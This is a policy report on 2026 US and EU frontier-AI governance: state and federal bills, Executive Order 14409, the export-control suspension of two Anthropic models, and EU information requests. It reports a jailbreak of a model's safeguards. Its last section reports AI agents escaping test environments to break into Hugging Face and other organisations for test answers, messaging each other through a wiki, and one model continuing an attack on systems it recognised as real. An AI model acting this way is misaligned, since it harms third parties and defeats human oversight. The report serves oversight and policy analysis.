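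- **The FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among its five original cosponsors.
- **The Senate draft** of September 2026, with its federal veto over unsafe models, went furthest.

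In June, OpenAI proposed its own plan, which it called "reverse federalism." Congress would write the contents of the three state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, nor the one from the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. In September, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends two days later. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doubts that this will end the patchwork of state laws but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

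### Should there be one national rule?

The three states' frontier laws use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and a company can meet all of their usual incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The audit is a real extra cost, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These facts weaken the usual case for a single national rule, which is that companies can't build one model for fifty sets of laws. Obernolte says his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The burden of complying with state laws could grow if New York's regulator writes detailed rules or if more states pass similar laws, and CSIS lists such bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

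Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that lawmakers in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. They have a point, because developers usually release the same model nationwide, so a California rule affects Texans who had no vote on it. The White House adds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. National security seems to be the best argument for federal law, because a state emergency office can't see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal a model and has no equivalent of CAISI to test models.

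Supporters of the state laws answer that the alternative so far has been no law. When he signed S.B. 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority when it has been deadlocked for years on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

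Congress can also learn from how state laws work in practice. A real incident exposed the gap in California's definition after about seven months, and Congress could avoid copying it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Much of the dispute over frontier models is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. LawAI called the Great American AI Act the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. LawAI's position seems right. A federal law with duties at least as strict as the states' could replace them with little loss, and S.B. 53 already lets companies follow equivalent federal rules on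 incidents. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker duties, the public would lose the only mandatory safety reporting in the country, while developers would save the modest cost of complying with three similar laws.

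## Executive Order 14409 and the order to suspend two Anthropic models

While Congress argued over a national law, the Trump administration dealt with frontier models through executive action. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers.

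### Why the White House wanted early access

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Its ability to work out exploits adds to the danger because it cuts the time a hacker needs to turn a flaw into an attack. By Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of flaws by June (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

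Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. A restricted release gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get a similar tool, but that time may be short. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The administration's relations with Anthropic were poor. Around March, soon after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. By May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies get around that decision and use Anthropic's new models.

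The White House was also considering an order on early government access to models. A draft asked developers to provide them up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the final order reduced the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

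Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share the task. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text in the Federal Register implies the following steps:

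1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials use the classified benchmark to assess the model's cyber capabilities and compare them with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

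The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as some accounts, including EDUCAUSE's, describe. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have a model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order is also unclear about who decides which models are covered. It tells the departments to determine the threshold for covered models, then says that "such a determination" is for the Director of the NSA, in consultation with others. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold but doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director the final say and points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST.

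The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the first danger listed in Order 14110, could fall below the threshold. Brianna Rosen of the think tank IAPS called the focus on cyber understandable. Mythos had just shown how urgent the cyber danger was, and the government can help fix software flaws. Section 2 of Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to repair first.

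Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, applies only to section 3. It doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit just by showing that officials had ignored section 3(c).

### A framework that the public has not seen

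On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model has to be closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release its weights, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither of these last two conditions.
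- During the government's 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Results from testing a nearly finished model are more relevant to the product people will use, but the developer has less time to fix a serious problem and more reason to argue that it is minor.

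The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The most capable open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to take part. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The framework would so do little about Chinese models, but that isn't a reason to leave out American open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering including open models.

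The White House decided not to publish the framework and declined to comment to Axios on the decision. The order doesn't require publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, but it does require the benchmark to be classified. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on known questions and foreign governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. These reasons apply much less to the rules on confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners.

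Keeping these rules secret could also weaken the programme. Companies that officials had not briefed might know too little about it to join, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box".

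Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Later that month the White House publicised a separate agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment covers how companies supervise themselves, so it doesn't settle which models the government should see before release.

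### CAISI's testing agreements

The government could already examine unreleased models through CAISI's agreements with five developers. The Commerce Department announced three of them, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. The companies agreed to hand over new models before deployment so that government scientists could look for security flaws. Officials hoped to identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse.

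The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block a release. Developers still have a practical reason to sign, because CAISI's scientists can find a weakness before an attacker does.

The public has learned little from this work. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the Commerce Department removed its announcement from its website without explanation, and the link later led to CAISI's own site. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has since told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Value The Markets is an investment website, so its report is weaker evidence than a published directive would be.

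Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in section 3, through the director of NIST, while the NSA has a central role. A company could therefore give the same model to CAISI under their agreement and to other agencies under the framework.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

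Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

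Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The restriction applied to foreign nationals worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore have cut off an American in Paris, who was allowed to use Fable, while letting through a French tourist in Boston, who was not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

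Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a specific set of code and fix any flaws, which is routine defensive work.

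After further tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its product, but others could repeat the test with models that were already available. If the results are right, anything in the Amazon report that the letter kept from foreign spies was available to them elsewhere. The letter might still have been a reasonable precaution on the first evening, when officials could not know whether a better version of the technique would unlock more of the model's abilities.

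Before the release, Anthropic had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with US officials, the British government's AI Security Institute and private organisations. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. When it released Fable, the company had warned that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. In its view, recalling every model that had one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

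On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked:

- whether other models had the same capability
- whether the department had tested them against the same standard
- whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before sending the directive
- what would persuade the department to restore access.

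The signatories included Jay Obernolte, who was also promoting a bill to override state AI laws, so the concern was not limited to people who generally favour stricter regulation.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They work quickly because the department doesn't have to publish a rule for the whole industry.

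Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

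The second ground fits the stated fear, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave it some factual basis. But the regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter restricted access for nearly every foreigner, including civilians from countries such as Canada.

A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users do not receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

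The department could respond that foreign companies can train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak under the existing rules. Those rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the controls on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also laborious, so by the same reasoning the risk of it shouldn't make a chatbot's answers an export.

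The department's procedure was also unusual. House members had asked whether the 2018 Act required the department to consult other agencies and the public before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

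Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the directive a week later, so the lawsuit lost its immediate purpose before a court could rule on whether the department may control access to a model. The department could therefore issue a similar directive again.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The exemption covered the listed organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable.

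Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable. The government could check Mythos's users, a short list of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Fable was for the general public, so its safety depended on safeguards that would work no matter who was using it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the technique described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

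Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for suspending Fable looks weaker. But Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's verdict.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
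- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and research
- work towards a shared industry standard for security and evaluations.

Much of what Anthropic promised built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the company might have agreed to it anyway. But it made these promises public on the day the government lifted the controls, and the Commerce Department had already cited the company's commitments as a reason to relax the controls.

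### Europe's requests for Mythos

The European Union spent months asking for access to Mythos. It had a binding law and the United States did not, but its position was weaker than Washington's. The AI Office could not demand access to models until 2 August, and that power applies to models on the EU market. Anthropic was giving Mythos to selected partners, and after the suspension the US government had a say in who they were.

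Anthropic and OpenAI were both settling with the US government who could use their strongest models. When Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations, it was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get its new models at first, and that it had told the government who they were.

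Order 14409 did not clarify whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, and this was still unknown when the framework was finished in August. The European Union declined to comment to Axios.

This affects European security directly. A hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as one in Chicago, but if only the Chicago hospital has early access to a model like Mythos, it can find flaws in its own systems months earlier. Europeans would still benefit when a software company fixes a flaw for all its customers, but they would get less help with software that only they use or with mistakes in how they set up their own networks.

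### How voluntary is the American approach?

Order 14409 is voluntary on paper. It sets no penalty for a company that doesn't participate, and the letter to Anthropic relied on other laws. The suspension also wasn't a punishment for refusing to cooperate, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release.

Cooperation did not protect Anthropic. Developers deciding whether to join the framework now know that the government can make them withdraw a product within hours, on evidence they may not see. Joining gives them a chance to hear objections before the product has customers. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

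OpenAI's limited release is better evidence of this pressure, because the company was responding to a request. It called the release a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that officials had to approve each user's access to the GPT-5.6 series. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the American approach as "soft compliance". In her view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk.

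Ji's description seems right for large American companies with closed models. They can choose whether to submit a model for review, but they can't count on being allowed to sell it if the government objects. A small company that the White House has not invited faces much less pressure, and a Chinese developer faces almost none.

### The case for flexibility and a proposed check on the NSA

A security-led process has advantages. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that they can't disclose at a civilian regulator's public hearing, and a secret benchmark is harder to game. Officials can also change the process quickly when a new model surprises them. Mythos appeared in April, the order followed in June, and the framework was finished in August, while the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it. Even the suspension lasted only 18 days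 and led to a stronger safeguard against the reported technique.

Speed is less of an advantage if officials act on a mistake. Anthropic and its customers lost access to Fable before the detailed review of the Amazon report. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

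The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director both set the secret standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can then catch an error. For example, if the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold without anyone noticing.

The federation proposes two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for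 trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The outside assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the assessors and already funds many of their projects. The assessors could still catch technical mistakes, the federation's main concern, but they might hesitate to challenge a decision the Pentagon cared about. The assessment would also take time, which matters when the government has only 30 days.

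Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be easier and should do little harm to security. A rural hospital or a small power company could see whether it qualified, and rivals could check whether the government was favouring certain firms. Neither change would have prevented the suspension of Fable and Mythos, because the Commerce Department acted under export-control law. Limiting that power would take a court ruling, a new act of Congress or a decision by the department to publish general rules. Mayer Brown suggests that such rules could add a temporary category to the export-control list, so that every developer would know which technical capabilities require a licence.

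## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the EU's first information requests

In July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. The European Commission has since questioned both companies, and in early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

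### What happened in the tests

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the intrusion.

OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. A week later the company added that the unreleased model was a research prototype "never intended for public release", and that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

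On 27 June, almost three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by agents on the company's network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI disclosed this in an August technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and then entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open, so they did not have to break out.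 In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

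By the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's search perhaps nobody would have known about it.

### From private notice to formal requests

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents privately before they became public, according to officials quoted in Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", which may be true of the Parliament but, by the officials' account, not of the Commission.

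The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the recipients, but said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

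More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to leave each other messages, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports these dates and the comments Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made to journalists on the same day.

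Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". When a journalist asked what powers the Act provided, he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He announced no plan to use these powers, though some headlines treated his answer as a threat. He wouldn't say when OpenAI had filed its report on the wiki. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

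On 14 October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that she again named no companies. But on the same day Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

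The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

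### Two sets of questions in August

News reports often treat the August requests as one inquiry into the hacking incidents. Virkkunen described two sets of questions with different recipients:

- **Security and evaluation.** Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
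- **Copyright and training data.** More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, and lists the subjects together as safety, security and how the companies train their models. A reader would assume that all of them had to answer questions about security. Mätzler's account suggests that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. That also fits the numbers better, since the drafters expected the code's safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to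 15 companies.

According to Cornelißen, the August requests also went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact, and in September the Commission would not say whether either had received a formal request. The two companies received the questions about the July incidents in October. The August round was therefore mostly a general compliance check, although it came soon after the hacks and covered some of the same weaknesses.

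### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The case against the Commission rests on two exclusions. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. On this reading, the most serious AI security incident so far probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules.

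Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

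The Act's text gives little support to the virus comparison, though the comparison is a good argument for having such a rule. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for others to distribute or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Article 2(8) denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accident hardly fits that definition.

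The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model is placed on the market, but OpenAI was testing Sol afterwards. Küsters describes the model involved as unreleased, which is true only of the prototype.

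The Commission's guidelines support this argument. Under them, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, before or after release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

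OpenAI could reply that the version it tested, with reduced safeguards, was not the product it sold in Europe. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which both versions count as the same model. The same rule could also cover the prototype if OpenAI built it from Sol's pre-training run. OpenAI did not say in its account whether it did so.

The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, includes duties that begin during development, such as approving a safety framework and deciding whether the risks are acceptable, so a signatory can't easily argue that its conduct before release is irrelevant. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, and its timetable is written for models that the company means to release. It therefore adds little to the case on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

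Anthropic's cases are harder to judge. The first of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 until 9 June, and then only to selected partners. In its account, Anthropic doesn't date each incident or say which models were on the EU market at the time. The internal research model would be the hardest for the Commission to reach.

Both companies could also object that the breaches happened before 2 August 2026. The duties for models with systemic risk had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission's case would be harder to challenge if it focused on how the companies have managed these risks since August.

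On the text alone, the Commission has a good case for models that were already on the market but a weak one for unreleased models. This is awkward because the prototype was the more capable of OpenAI's two models. Küsters thinks the Commission should clarify, through the code, guidance or a separate mechanism, how companies must report incidents from pre-release tests. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft.

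### The same incidents under American rules

No US rule in force in July 2026 clearly required either company to report the break-ins.

| Rule | Report required? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably for a model already on the EU market; doubtful for a prototype | AI Office | Five days, if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's S.B. 53 | No, according to the state's view of the OpenAI attack | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents the law covers |
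| Executive Order 14409 | No | None | None |
| Executive Order 14110, had it still been in force | Probably, as part of the results of red-team tests | Commerce Department | None for incidents; quarterly reports under the proposed rule |

Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so a five-day EU deadline would have expired on 29 July, the day before the company published its account. Anthropic informed the Commission before publication, but the exact day isn't public. It is unclear when the five days would have started for OpenAI, because the company has not said when it first connected its test with the attack on Hugging Face.

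Anthropic's incidents seem even further from S.B. 53's reporting threshold than OpenAI's. They did no harm on the scale the law requires, and the models had not deceived Anthropic, which had itself incorrectly told them they had no internet access. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they use nearly the same definitions, so they probably wouldn't have required a report either.

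Order 14409 does not require incident reports, and officials were still writing its voluntary framework in July. The framework would not have helped much with the prototype, because it covers models that developers are about to release, and OpenAI had no plans to release this one. The company could have voluntarily reported the software flaws its models found to the clearinghouse set up under the order, but it reported them to the software's maker.

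Biden's Order 14110 applied to models in development, whether or not the company meant to sell them. It would therefore have covered the prototype if OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it, which is likely for a model more capable than Sol. Companies had to report their red-team results, and OpenAI would have found it hard to leave out a hacking test that ended with a real break-in. The Commerce Department could then have asked follow-up questions about the failed containment.

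The department's proposed rule would have required quarterly reports, so the government might not have received a full account of a July break-in until October or November. Order 14110 would have covered more models than the EU rules, but the EU's five-day deadline is much better suited to an emergency.

American authorities have used other powers instead. On 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. These demands can reveal a lot about incidents officials already know of, but they don't oblige a company to report new ones. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down any model that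 cost at least $100 million to train.

### Can the AI Office do the job?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ, partly because they come from different dates and count different groups:

- In a parliamentary reply before August 2026, Virkkunen gave a total of more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
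- In late July The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.
- On 31 July McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether these overlap with the other figures.
- An undated page by the European Commission gives a total of more than 125.
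- After enforcement began, the office started recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring the total to about 165, according to the news site Forkast.

About 40 people therefore seem to have been working on the most advanced models when enforcement began. Pour Demain recommended 160 supervisors for all general-purpose models by 2030. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

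The EU AI Office also struggles to hire for reasons beyond money. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

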